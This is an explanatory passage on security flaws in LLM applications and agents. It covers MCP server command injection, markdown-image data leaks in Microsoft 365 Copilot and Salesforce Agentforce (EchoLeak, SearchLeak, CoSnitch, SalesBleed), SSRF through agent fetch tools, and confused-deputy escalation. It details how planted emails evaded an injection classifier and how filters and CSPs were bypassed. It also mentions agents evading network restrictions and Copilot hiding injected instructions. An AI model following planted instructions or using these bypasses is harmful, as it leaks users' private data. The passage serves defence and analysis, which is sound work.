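MCP servers have had a simpler version of the problem. *CVE-2025-54073* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a server that looked up software documentation for models and put its input into a shell command without checking it. GitHub's *GHSA-8JX2-RHFH-Q928* (2026) describes the same mistake in godot-mcp, a server with tools for creating and editing game scenes. It passed the path to the user's project to a function that starts a shell. A shell gives special meaning to certain characters, much as SQL does to the apostrophe, so part of a path meant as data can run as a command.

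The developers of godot-mcp fixed the command injection flaw by switching to a function that starts the program directly, with no shell to interpret special characters. This is the closest equivalent to a parameterised query for shell commands. The fix did not involve the model, and it protects the server even if an attacker fully controls what the model writes in the affected field.

Template injection can happen before or after the model runs. In March 2025, GitHub's *GHSA-793v-gxfp-9q9h* (2025) recorded a flaw in spacy-llm, a library that adds language models to text-analysis software. Until version 0.7.3 fixed the flaw, an attacker who controlled the library's template field could run code on the machine. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, cite this case as an example of model-generated content leading to code execution. This seems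 wrong, because spacy-llm uses the template to build the prompt, so the attacker's code runs before the model receives anything.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an agent program in which one component passed the model's response to a template engine as the template itself. If an attacker got the model to write template instructions, the engine executed them. A fixed template with a placeholder for the response would have displayed the same instructions as text.

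The same distinction applies to deserialization flaws. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail* describes a flaw in vLLM, a program that runs language models on servers. Users could submit a prompt as ready-made embeddings instead of text. vLLM loaded them without enough checking, so a malformed set could crash the server or possibly run an attacker's code. The data came straight from the user, so the flaw is conventional even though vLLM is built entirely for language models.

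vLLM's first fix was incomplete. GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) explains that it only switched the feature off by default. Anyone who turned it on again was still exposed to crashes.

By contrast, the most common route for attacking LangChain was through certain fields of the model's response, according to LangChain's advisory. An attacker can control these fields through prompt injection. LangChain saves objects as text and later rebuilds them, using a special label to recognise its own objects. The saving function did not escape outside data containing the same label, so LangChain later mistook that data for one of its own objects. An attacker could use this to read passwords and keys stored in the server's settings. Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* reprints the advisory, which GitHub's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM*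 (2025) dates to December 23, 2025.

The label causes the same problem as the apostrophe in O'Reilly, because the software reads unescaped data as syntax. LangChain corrected the escaping, and also changed its defaults so that it rebuilds only listed types of object and no longer loads secrets automatically. The new defaults are the more useful change if somebody finds another gap in the escaping. However, in May 2026, GitHub's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026) recorded a further flaw in LangChain, where older code still used lists that allowed too many types.

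### Sandboxes for code that has to run

The fixes for godot-mcp and LangChain work because neither program needed to treat the text as a command. Coding agents do need to run commands, and better models have not removed the danger. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes how prompt injection led to unauthorised code execution in Claude Code and Codex, running 2026 models, when users asked them to check third-party software for vulnerabilities.

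Some agents ask the user to approve commands, and many check each command against a list of forbidden patterns. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports a survey in which the security firm Adversa AI found that attackers could get past the command filters of all but one agent.

A sandbox runs the code in an environment that restricts what any command can reach, so it does not depend on recognising bad commands. Developers can build one at several levels, and each has had problems.

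PandasAI, a library for asking questions about tables of data, tried to restrict generated Python code to certain words and functions. Liu and colleagues credited its developers with taking security seriously, but found two ways to run forbidden code and a third flaw that exposed files. Python has so many built-in connections between its parts that it is difficult to list every one that should be forbidden.

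A container restricts the whole process, whatever language it uses. Auto-GPT's container stopped the attacks that worked on other frameworks, but it made the program noticeably slower. Before Liu and colleagues' study, other researchers had found that generated code could escape by overwriting a file that controlled the container's setup (CVE-2023-37273).

Running the code on a separate rented machine keeps it off the application's server, but the code still needs data. Suppose the office assistant copies all 3,000 sales rows to such a machine for analysis, and the machine can connect to the internet. Malicious code could send the rows to an attacker without escaping the machine. The developer also has to restrict the data and the network connection, which may stop the code from downloading a library it needs. The agents at OpenAI that got around their network restrictions did so through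 a service meant to provide such downloads.

Isolation also fails if the agent has access to both sides of it. Microsoft (2026) described a flaw in AutoGen Studio, a tool for building agents, that arose because an agent could both open untrusted web pages and connect to powerful services on its own machine. Those services needed to check who was contacting them, even when the connection came from the same machine. Microsoft found the problem during development and fixed it before the affected part reached the public package.

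The two applications in LLMSmith's sample that had successfully protected their code execution ran the generated Python in the user's browser, with a tool called Pyodide. Liu and colleagues consider this a fundamental solution to remote code execution on the server, though they found it rare, probably because Pyodide supports fewer libraries and can be very slow to load the first time. It suits cases where the user who asked for the code is the one it could harm. But if the instructions came from a stranger's document, the stranger's code runs in the browser of the person who opened the document, and may be able to access anything the web page can.

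## Model output shown on screen: scripts, links and images that leak data

A web browser is an interpreter too, so an application that only displays the model's answer can still have an injection flaw. Cross-site scripting (XSS) happens when a page includes a script from an attacker's text without neutralising it. The browser cannot distinguish this script from the page's own code and runs it with the same powers, so it can read whatever the page shows and send requests as the logged-in user.

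LoLLMs, the chat application whose summaries could repeat a script hidden in a document, had this flaw. Security teams often dismiss "self-XSS", in which victims must enter the attack themselves. Nastaj argues that the LoLLMs flaw is not self-XSS, because an outsider can write the document that the victim uploads. The argument is even stronger for an assistant that reads incoming email, because the victim does not have to upload anything.

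### Leaking data without a script

Models usually format their answers in markdown, a notation that uses ordinary punctuation to mark headings, links and images. The application converts the markdown into a web page. To show an image, the browser requests it from the address in the markdown, usually without the user doing anything. The address can contain almost any text, so the request can leak data to the server that receives it.

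Suppose the office assistant has read a planted email, and its answer about O'Reilly includes an image from the attacker's site. The model has written O'Reilly's total spending into the image's address. When the employee's browser requests the image, the attacker's server logs the address, as web servers normally do. The image doesn't have to exist, because the request already contains the figure. The attack requires no script or browser bug. A link can leak the same figure, but only if the employee clicks it.

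This leak is model-mediated because it needs a model that can both read the private figure and write the image's address. An attacker typing into a form could make a page show an outside image, as many discussion forums allow, but could not put O'Reilly's total into the address without already knowing it.

### Encoding, link removal and CSP

The oldest defence against XSS is output encoding. The program replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML, the language of web pages, with codes that make the browser display them as text. For example, it replaces `<` with `&lt;`, so the browser shows an angle bracket instead of treating it as the start of a tag. Escaping the apostrophe in O'Reilly follows the same idea.

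Encoding everything also removes the tables and links that make an answer easy to read. Most chat applications therefore allow some formatting, often including images, and need another defence against harmful link and image addresses. One option is to remove any link or image whose site is not on a permitted list. This works only if the program recognises every way of writing a link.

A Content Security Policy (CSP) moves the check to the browser. The server sends the policy with the page, and the browser refuses to load images, scripts and other resources from sites the policy doesn't list. The browser checks the actual request, so the notation the model used doesn't matter. However, the policy doesn't control what a permitted site does after receiving a request, so a permitted site that fetches other addresses on request can pass the private text along.

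| Defence | Attacker's script | Image from an outside site | Outside link that the user clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode all output | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it, along with all other formatting |
| Remove links and images that lead to unlisted sites | No effect | Blocks it if the filter recognises the notation | Blocks it if the filter recognises the notation |
| CSP | Blocks it if the policy restricts scripts | Blocks it unless a permitted site relays the request | No effect |

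### EchoLeak

Data leaks through images appeared soon after chatbots began reading web pages. Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, traces them to June 18, 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated one in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Greshake and colleagues had also manipulated that chatbot that year. In 2024, Zenity's Michael Bargury showed at the Black Hat security conference that an attacker could get Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak data.

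Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs, and it can read the email and files its user can open. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group at Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending one email. Aim Labs called the attack EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from the group's account.

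The attack began when the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Willison (2025) reports in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the researchers made retrieval more likely by filling the email with passages on topics that staff often ask about, such as leave. The planted text then led Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information available to it and write it into the address of an image.

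Three safeguards should have prevented this, and they failed in the following order:

1. Microsoft used a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injection, to check incoming text. The researchers phrased the email as a request to a human colleague and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through.
2. A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers. Markdown has two notations for them, a common one and a lesser-known one that puts the address on a separate line. The filter covered only the common one.
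3. The page's CSP blocked images from unknown sites but permitted Microsoft Teams. One Teams service would fetch any address it received, so it passed the data to the attacker's server.

Willison describes the Teams service as an open redirect, which would send the browser on to another site. Reddy and Gujral say the service fetches the address itself. This explains the leak better, because a browser also applies the CSP to the destination of a redirect.

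The employee would have seen little more than a broken image. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so the answer did not show that an outsider's message had influenced it.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. After partial work in April, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies disclosed the flaw publicly on June 11, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. That is true in that it worked on a widely used product, but nobody is known to have lost data.

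GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) lists two severity scores for CVE-2025-32711, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Microsoft and the NVD both rated the attack as easy and as needing no action from the user. Only Microsoft counted a slight effect on data integrity and harm beyond the vulnerable component, which implies that the attack crossed a boundary between separately protected systems.

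Reddy and Gujral propose wrapping outsiders' text in tags and instructing the model never to obey anything inside them. That would probably help, but like other labels in a prompt, it doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. They also propose keeping outside email separate from internal documents when the program builds a prompt. This is more reliable if code enforces it, but the office assistant could no longer compare a customer's complaint with that customer's sales records in one request, and such questions are much of the reason for having the assistant.

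### SearchLeak

On June 15, 2026, a year after EchoLeak became public, the security company Varonis disclosed another leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack chain in which the victim clicked once on a link to a genuine Microsoft site. Companies' anti-phishing tools were unlikely to flag the link because the site was genuine.

Copilot's search page accepted a query in its web address so that people could share or save a search. The page passed this text to the model, which could follow instructions in it as well as search for it. An attacker could therefore write a link that made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put what it found into an image's address.

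Links that trigger actions in a logged-in user's account are an old problem, known as cross-site request forgery. An ordinary search page that ran a query from a link would do little harm, because it would only show users their own results. Here the link was dangerous because the model would do more than search, so this first step is model-mediated. The next two steps were conventional bugs.

The first was a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on which of two events happens first. To neutralise dangerous HTML, Microsoft made Copilot's page display answers as plain code, but the page did this only once an answer was complete. It showed the answer piece by piece as the model produced it, so the browser requested the image before the safeguard took effect.

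The second was in the CSP, which blocked the attacker's site but permitted Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing lets people search with an image by giving its address, which Bing's servers then fetch. The victim's browser sent such a request to Bing, and Bing fetched an address on the attacker's site that contained the private text. This fetch is a form of server-side request forgery, and the CSP could not stop it because the browser did not make it.

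Varonis demonstrated the chain by extracting an email's subject line. Subject lines sometimes contain login codes, and The Hacker News points out that an attacker who read such a code within a few minutes could take over an account. Copilot could also reach calendars, meeting notes and any indexed file the victim was allowed to open.

Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 and fixed it on its own servers. Varonis published a demonstration and reported no real attacks. Microsoft labelled the flaw critical but scored it 6.5, while the NVD scored it 7.5. The standard formula gives a leak of this kind 6.5 if the victim has to do something first and 7.5 if not, so the single click may account for the difference.

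Companies using Copilot could not have fixed any of the three steps, because all of them were in Microsoft's service. The Hacker News suggests that these companies let Copilot index less data, which limits what a future leak could expose.

### Reprompt and CoSnitch

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an earlier attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. It also needed one click, on a link that carried the attacker's instructions, but no image. The instructions made Copilot fetch a web page with private text in the address. Microsoft had a safeguard that removed sensitive text from such addresses, but it checked only the first request, so the text got through on the second. The attacker's site could then reply with further instructions and collect more data, even after the victim had closed the tab.

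*Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration* (Underhill, 2026) reported the attack on January 14, after Microsoft had fixed it. Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product, but the researchers were surprised to find later that its search page also accepted instructions from a link. This became the first step of SearchLeak.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a third one-click attack, again on Copilot Personal. An undocumented setting in a link made Copilot run a request as soon as the page opened. Copilot could then read the victim's email, files and calendar from connected accounts, including Gmail and Google Drive, and send the contents out by fetching a page.

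A related flaw let a web page that the user asked Copilot to summarise add instructions to Copilot's long-term memory. The instructions affected later conversations, even after a password change, until the user deleted them from memory.

The researchers learned about the undocumented setting by asking Copilot why a link could not run a request automatically. Copilot's answer named the setting and the protections that were supposed to disable it. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* speculates that Microsoft responded by instructing Copilot not to explain its safeguards. That change alone would have left the setting working for anyone who knew about it. Ordinary code read the setting and ran the request, and a developer could remove that code without changing the model, although the article says CoSnitch was not a bug in the code.

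Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025 and saw no sign that anyone had exploited it. Microsoft finished the fix on August 18, 2026, about eight months later, compared with about four months for EchoLeak.

### SalesBleed

Salesforce, which sells software for keeping records of customers and sales, had a similar problem with its Agentforce agents. Many companies that use Salesforce put a public contact form on their website, and each submission becomes a record in the company's database. An agent that later reads the record also reads whatever a stranger typed into the form.

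*ForcedLeak* (Willison, 2025) describes how Sasi Levi of Noma Security used such a form to make an agent put customers' email addresses into an image URL. The page's CSP allowed a domain whose registration had expired, so an outsider could register it. Salesforce regained the domain and began restricting agents to a list of trusted URLs (The Hacker News, 2025). In April 2026, Capsule Security found further leaks through public forms in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio (OECD, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce*, 2026).

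Zenity's researchers published SalesBleed on September 24, 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that the researchers planted instructions through the same kind of form and obtained company names and deal sizes. Nobody at the company had to click on anything. The agent could have retrieved anything else its database tool could reach.

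The data got past the list of trusted addresses through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of site names. A computer normally looks up a site's name before contacting the site, and the lookup can reach the name owner's server. If the name contains private text, the owner can receive that text even if the site never loads. Zenity reported the flaw in June, and Salesforce finished fixing the filter on August 18.

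### Which repair would have broken each chain?

The table lists the mistakes in each chain and marks each one as conventional or model-mediated.

| Chain | Misplaced trust | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Copilot followed instructions in an outsider's email | Model-mediated |
| EchoLeak | The filter covered only one of two notations for links and images | Conventional |
| EchoLeak | The CSP permitted a Teams service that fetched any address | Conventional |
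| SearchLeak | Copilot followed instructions from a link | Model-mediated |
| SearchLeak | The page displayed the answer before neutralising it | Conventional |
| SearchLeak | The CSP permitted Bing, which fetched addresses on request | Conventional |
| Reprompt | Copilot followed instructions from a link | Model-mediated |
| Reprompt | The check on outgoing addresses covered only the first request | Conventional |
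| CoSnitch | Copilot followed instructions that a link ran automatically | Model-mediated |
| CoSnitch | Copilot could fetch any page after reading private data | Model-mediated |
| SalesBleed | The agent followed instructions in a record from a public form | Model-mediated |
| SalesBleed | The address filter missed data that escaped through DNS | Conventional |

The attack depended on every step, so fixing any one of them would have stopped it as published. Some fixes would have protected against more variations of the attack than others.

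In EchoLeak, closing the Teams route would have stopped the image, but an employee who clicked a link written in the notation the filter missed would still have sent the data. A filter that recognized both markdown notations would have stopped both the image and the link. It is safest to filter after the program converts the markdown, because both notations produce the same HTML.

The best single fix for SearchLeak was to sanitise the answer before displaying it, as Varonis recommends. The page could still have shown the answer piece by piece if it sanitised each piece first. Removing Bing's image search from the permitted sites would also have stopped the published attack, but another researcher might have found a different permitted site that fetched URLs.

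Changing the display would not have stopped Reprompt or CoSnitch, because Copilot fetched the address itself, without the user's browser. Making the user press Enter before a request from a link could run would have stopped both attacks, although some people would press it without reading the request. It would not have prevented the attack on Copilot's memory, which started from a page the user had chosen to summarise. Checking every outgoing address would have helped against Reprompt, and restricting which sites Copilot could contact after reading private data would have protected against both Reprompt and CoSnitch.

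SalesBleed worked only because the agent could show links or images. An agent that processes enquiries from a public form could use only plain text, with little inconvenience to the sales staff.

The office assistant needs links, but the model does not have to write their addresses. The program already has a record of each file and email it opened, so the model could give a document's number and the program could supply the address. This is the same approach as the fixed database query. The program would also have to refuse images from outside sites. The assistant could no longer recommend a web page it had not opened, which seems a reasonable limitation for an application that reads confidential files.

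### Why the leaks returned to Copilot

On December 3, 2026, the security company Cato Networks published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) presents them as successors to EchoLeak. Like EchoLeak, they needed only an email that the victim never opened. The data got out through an image's address, a link to a saved file, and code that Copilot ran (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). The code was supposed to run in a sandbox that could not contact outside sites, but that restriction failed.

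Microsoft fixed the vulnerabilities behind the three attacks on September 17, November 11 and November 15, and Cato knew of no exploitation. The image attack again sent its data through Bing, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026). *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same team had found EchoLeak and now thinks "too little progress has been made."

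These leaks recur partly because assistants for office work are designed to handle both private data and text from strangers. Willison calls the combination of these two with a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Prompt injection has no complete remedy, so preventing leaks depends heavily on blocking every way to send data out.

Data can leak through many routes, including Microsoft's own services. A Microsoft page would naturally permit images from trusted sites such as Teams and Bing. But a content security policy that permits a whole site also permits every service on it, including any that a separate team built to fetch URLs. To keep the list of permitted sites safe, someone would have to review all those services and repeat the review whenever one changed.

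Fixes also did not carry over from one version of Copilot to another. Microsoft had fixed Reprompt by January, but instructions in a link still worked in the business version that Varonis tested for SearchLeak. A company with several assistants needs to test each one against attacks reported against any of them.

Researchers have good reason to keep examining Copilot because it is widely used and holds valuable data, and each published attack gives them a place to start. The number of reports is therefore not evidence that Copilot is less secure than its competitors. Agentforce, another company's product, leaked data in much the same way.

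No attacks using CoSnitch are known, but attempts may have gone unnoticed. Varonis can look for signs of them from outside, but it cannot inspect all of Microsoft's records. Even with full access to those records, attacks would be hard to find, because Varonis found that the request carrying the stolen data looked the same on the network as Copilot's request for any other page.

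## Server-side request forgery through tools that fetch web addresses

In SearchLeak, Bing fetched an address that the page's security policy blocked the victim's browser from contacting. A server that fetches addresses can do more damage inside a private network, because it can also return data that outsiders are not meant to see.

*Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, a page on the web developer reference site MDN, illustrates the attack with a program that fetches an image from any address a visitor supplies. If the program can reach the company's internal network, the visitor can supply the address of an internal page and read the response. That page may not require a password, because whoever set it up assumed that only staff could connect.

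### Metadata services

Many companies run their software on machines rented from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A program on such a machine often needs credentials to access the company's storage or databases. So that companies don't have to leave passwords on the disk, cloud providers run a metadata service that programs on the machine can contact to get a temporary credential called a token.

The older kind of metadata service requires no password and accepts any request that comes from the machine. In an SSRF attack, the fetching tool sends the request from the machine, so the service issues the token and the tool returns it to the attacker like any other page. The token carries whatever permissions the company gave the machine. A blog post, *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026), cites the 2019 breach at the American bank Capital One as the standard example.

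### When a fetch becomes a flaw

The catalogue entry for SSRF, reproduced in GCVE's *CWE-918*, describes a server that retrieves the contents of a web address without sufficiently ensuring that the request goes to "the expected destination". The office assistant works as intended when it opens a customer's website, even if the site turns out to be malicious. If the same tool will open the payroll system for anyone who supplies the address, it has an SSRF flaw.

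Server-side request forgery is a conventional flaw, but a model can supply the address. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-5276* (2025) describes an MCP server for converting web pages to markdown, where a planted prompt could cause the model to call the tool with an address chosen by an attacker. Limiting where the server may connect would protect the internal network regardless of the address the model supplied.

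### Copilot Studio and custom GPTs

Copilot Studio is a Microsoft product for building chatbots. The builder can choose a key phrase that makes the chatbot send a web request to an address the builder picks. In 2024 the security company Tenable used this feature to reach the internal systems on which Microsoft ran the product.

Microsoft had blocked requests sent directly to the metadata service, according to Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio*. The researchers instead entered the address of their own server, which replied with a redirect, a standard response that sends a program to another address. Copilot Studio followed the redirect to the metadata service. That service accepts only requests with certain headers, which are lines of information sent with a request, but builders had enough control over the headers to meet this requirement.

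Using the token, the researchers found an internal database and the keys to read and change its contents. The database accepted connections only from Microsoft's infrastructure, so they sent their requests through the chatbot, which ran on that infrastructure. They could also contact other machines on the local network without restriction.

Different customers' chatbots shared these systems. Tenable found no other customer's data immediately accessible, but did not know how much harm someone could do with write access. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Vulnerability Led to Information Disclosure* reports that Microsoft's August 6, 2024 advisory described the flaw (CVE-2024-38206, severity 8.5) as fully mitigated.

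OpenAI made much the same mistake in ChatGPT. Users can build a custom GPT, a version of the chatbot for a particular purpose, and define "Actions" that connect it to outside services. In November 2025 Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security, disclosed that an Action could reach the metadata service of the Microsoft cloud machines behind ChatGPT. As in Copilot Studio, the software checked the address the builder entered but not where the request ended up. A token obtained this way could have given access to unspecified parts of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure*. Krut said OpenAI rated the flaw as high severity and fixed it quickly.

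In both products, a person entered the address on a settings page, which is almost exactly the web form in the test for conventional flaws. Neither attack involved fooling a model, so even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented them.

LibreChat, an open-source alternative to ChatGPT, had a similar Actions feature, but its default settings did not restrict which services an agent could contact (GCVE, 2026).

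Attackers look for such flaws. ThaiCERT's *SSRF Vulnerability in Open-Source ChatGPT Developed by Chinese Developer Exploited in Attacks* (2025) reports that the security firm Veriti counted 10,479 attempts in one week to exploit one in an unofficial program modelled on ChatGPT. The flaw was rated only medium severity. All the attempts came from a single internet address, so one person with a script may have made them, and the count does not show how many succeeded.

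### MarkItDown and the 36.7% estimate

Fetching content is one of the most common things MCP servers do. Microsoft's MarkItDown server converts documents to markdown for models to read, and accepts a web address in place of a file. In January 2026 the security company BlueRock reported that the server put no limits on that address. According to Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways*, an attacker could use MarkItDown on an Amazon machine with the older metadata service to extract the machine's credentials and perhaps take over the company's cloud account.

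Microsoft replied that the scenario posed no significant risk to customers, because a user would have to deliberately use the feature in a way "outside its intended design and normal usage patterns". The company responded similarly to a report that other programs on a developer's machine could read private files through MarkItDown, saying that the tool was working as designed, with the user's own privileges (OX Security's *MarkItDown MCP Exposes Developer Machines to File Theft*).

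This is a fair answer if MarkItDown runs on someone's own laptop and that person decides what it opens, since they gain no access they didn't already have. It is a poor answer for a shared server, which may have access that the caller lacks. It also does not account for the model, which may supply a dangerous address after reading a planted document, even if the user does nothing unusual.

According to Bishop Fox's *Otto Support*, the recommended fix is to accept connections only from the same machine, because MarkItDown cannot check who is calling. This keeps strangers out, but if the assistant runs on that machine too, it would not stop the assistant from asking MarkItDown to fetch an address planted by an attacker.

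Microsoft has treated SSRF as a vulnerability in other MCP servers. *From Azure SSRF to RSAC Stage* (Dumbris, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Microsoft registered one in its Azure MCP Server with a severity of 8.8. Tenable found another Microsoft server that was supposed to read a single documentation site but accepted any host. It is hard to dispute where that server was meant to connect, but nobody had written down the expected destinations for a general document converter.

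BlueRock also scanned more than 7,000 publicly exposed MCP servers for the same pattern and judged 36.7% of them, or roughly 2,570, to be "potentially vulnerable" to SSRF. *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* includes that qualification when it quotes the percentage but omits it when it gives the number of servers.

BlueRock's estimate of 36.7% probably comes from matching servers against rules, not from attacking them, because its *MCP Trust Registry*, a public site with security ratings, lists the rules that each scanned server triggers. A rule can detect a tool that accepts any address, but it can't easily establish who can call the tool or whether the machine has anything worth reaching. Oliveira and Fiser's *Hunt Them All* found that only 4.1% of the flaws AI had flagged in MCP servers were exploitable. That study used a different method, so its rate can't be applied to BlueRock's figure, but 36.7%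 is better read as the share of servers worth checking.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin's account that Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital agency and an Indonesian city all fixed a server-side request forgery flaw in their MCP servers. The flaw probably recurred partly because each developer had to think of the necessary check independently. Syed's June 2026 draft, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, notes that the MCP specification set no binding security requirements.

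### Two servers that needed a second fix

The unofficial server mcp-atlassian, with more than 4 million downloads, is the most popular MCP server for Jira and Confluence, Atlassian's products for tracking work and sharing documents. It normally connects to the Atlassian site of the company using it. But a request header could contain a different site's address, and the server would connect there without checking the address (CVE-2026-27826).

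In its networked mode, mcp-atlassian also accepted connections by default from anyone who could reach it, with no password. Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* points out that an attacker therefore did not need prompt injection, which works only if the model follows the injected instructions. A second flaw let callers write files anywhere the server could, and the two together allowed someone on the same network to take control of the machine. The maintainer released a fix for both on February 24, 2026, five days after receiving the full reports. Pluto Security had seen no attacks when it published.

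*CVE-2026-27826 Detail*, an entry in NIST's US National Vulnerability Database, explains that the mistake lay in code that handled requests before they reached any tool, so a review that analyzed only the tools would have missed it. The entry adds that the attacker's site could return its own text, which the model would receive as the result of a tool call. In this way, an ordinary SSRF flaw can become a route for indirect prompt injection.

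Grafana, a program for monitoring computer systems, had a similar header in its official MCP server, which holds a token for the company's Grafana account. In July 2026, Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header* (2026) disclosed that a caller could use the header to name another destination, and the server would send the token there. The fix stopped the server from sending the token to unintended destinations.

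However, the server still made the request and returned the reply. Pillar Security reported this on August 2, and Grafana Labs published *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header (grafana_api_request)* (2026) on August 11. This second flaw (CVE-2026-19516) has a severity of 9.1, compared with 8.6 for the first. In *Valid, But Never Issued*, Fogel (2026) argues that a server's position on the network gives it authority, just as its token does. The July fix protected only the token, so a caller could still use the server to reach systems that would have refused a direct connection from the caller.

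### The conventional defence

Suppose the office assistant opens a customer's website, and the site redirects it to the payroll system. Web developers have five standard measures against this, which apply in the following order:

1. **Permitted destinations.** The program compares the address with a list of sites that the tool needs. For the Grafana server that might be a single site. A list of forbidden addresses is weaker because somebody has to think of them all. The MCP Registry, a public directory of MCP servers, had such a list, and GCVE (2026) records that it missed several less common kinds of internal address.
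2. **The resolved address.** A site's owner decides which numerical address its name leads to, and can make a public-looking name lead to an internal machine. The program should therefore look up the name, refuse internal addresses, and connect to the exact address it checked. The first fix for mcp-atlassian looked up the name once for the check and again for the connection, and an attacker could arrange for the two answers to differ. GitLab's *GHSA-489g-7rxv-6c8q* (2026) gives 0.22.0 as the version that closed this gap.
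3. **Redirects.** The program repeats both checks each time a site sends it elsewhere. Copilot Studio did not, and Bishop Fox describes the same omission in the agent program OpenClaw, in the part that downloads plugins.
4. **Outbound network rules.** A firewall, or a container with no route to the internal network, blocks the connection even if the program's own checks have a bug.
5. **Hardened metadata services.** Amazon's newer version makes a program obtain a session token, using a special type of request, before it will issue credentials. A simple fetching tool cannot send that type of request.

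In the example, the first two checks would let the assistant open the customer's site if the site is on the list, and the third would stop the redirect. If the developer had forgotten the third check, the network rules would still keep the assistant from reaching payroll.

The later measures are worth having because developers keep getting the earlier ones wrong. On December 2, 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) listed a flaw of severity 9.2 in the functions that mcp-fetch-server used to validate addresses. Hardened metadata services also have a gap. Grafana's tool let callers choose the type of request and its headers, and in a controlled test Pillar Security used it to complete the newer procedure and collect dummy credentials. Petri reported that most Amazon machines still used the older version. A simpler precaution is to give the machine no credentials, which *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY*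 recommends for a document converter like MarkItDown.

### Agents that may browse anywhere

A research or shopping agent has to open sites that its developer has never heard of, so it can't be limited to a list of permitted destinations. The other four measures still work. Bishop Fox's rule is that a tool for reading public pages should not be able to reach any internal address. A developer can enforce this, and remove most of the SSRF problem, by running the browser on a separate machine with no credentials and no route to the company's network.

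A check that refuses only internal addresses may miss a service that is reachable from outside but gives special treatment to requests from certain machines. The database in the Copilot Studio case, for example, accepted connections from anywhere in a range of Microsoft addresses. The agent should therefore browse from an address that no other system trusts.

Private data is harder to protect because an agent that has read confidential files can write their contents into the address of an ordinary public site, as Copilot did in Reprompt and CoSnitch. The request would pass all the remaining checks because nothing is wrong with the destination. Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including indirect prompt injections and ways to extract private information from users' memories and chat histories. An application that is fully protected against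 SSRF may still leak data of this kind.

Keeping browsing apart from private data can reduce the damage. When the office assistant needs the new name of a customer that has rebranded, it could pass only the old name to a separate browsing agent that has no access to mail or files. An attacker who controls a malicious page could then learn little beyond the old name. The browsing agent might still return a false name, which address checks would not catch.

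## Privilege escalation: acting with someone else's authority

Server-side request forgery exploits a server's position on the network. Attackers can exploit an account's permissions in much the same way, by getting a program with those permissions to act for them.

Privilege escalation means gaining access or powers beyond those a system's owner has granted. An intern who reads the payroll without permission has escalated their privileges, whether they stole a password, exploited a bug or asked a program that has access. In the last case the program is a confused deputy, and exploiting one is a way to escalate privileges.

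*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation by agents more broadly, as any action that exceeds the least privilege the user's task requires. By this definition, an assistant that opens the payroll while summarising complaints has escalated its privileges even if its user is the finance director, who is allowed to read the payroll.

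### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the incident with a few details changed.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing file. Customers could tell the compiler where to save debugging information, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that directory, then let it overwrite the file.

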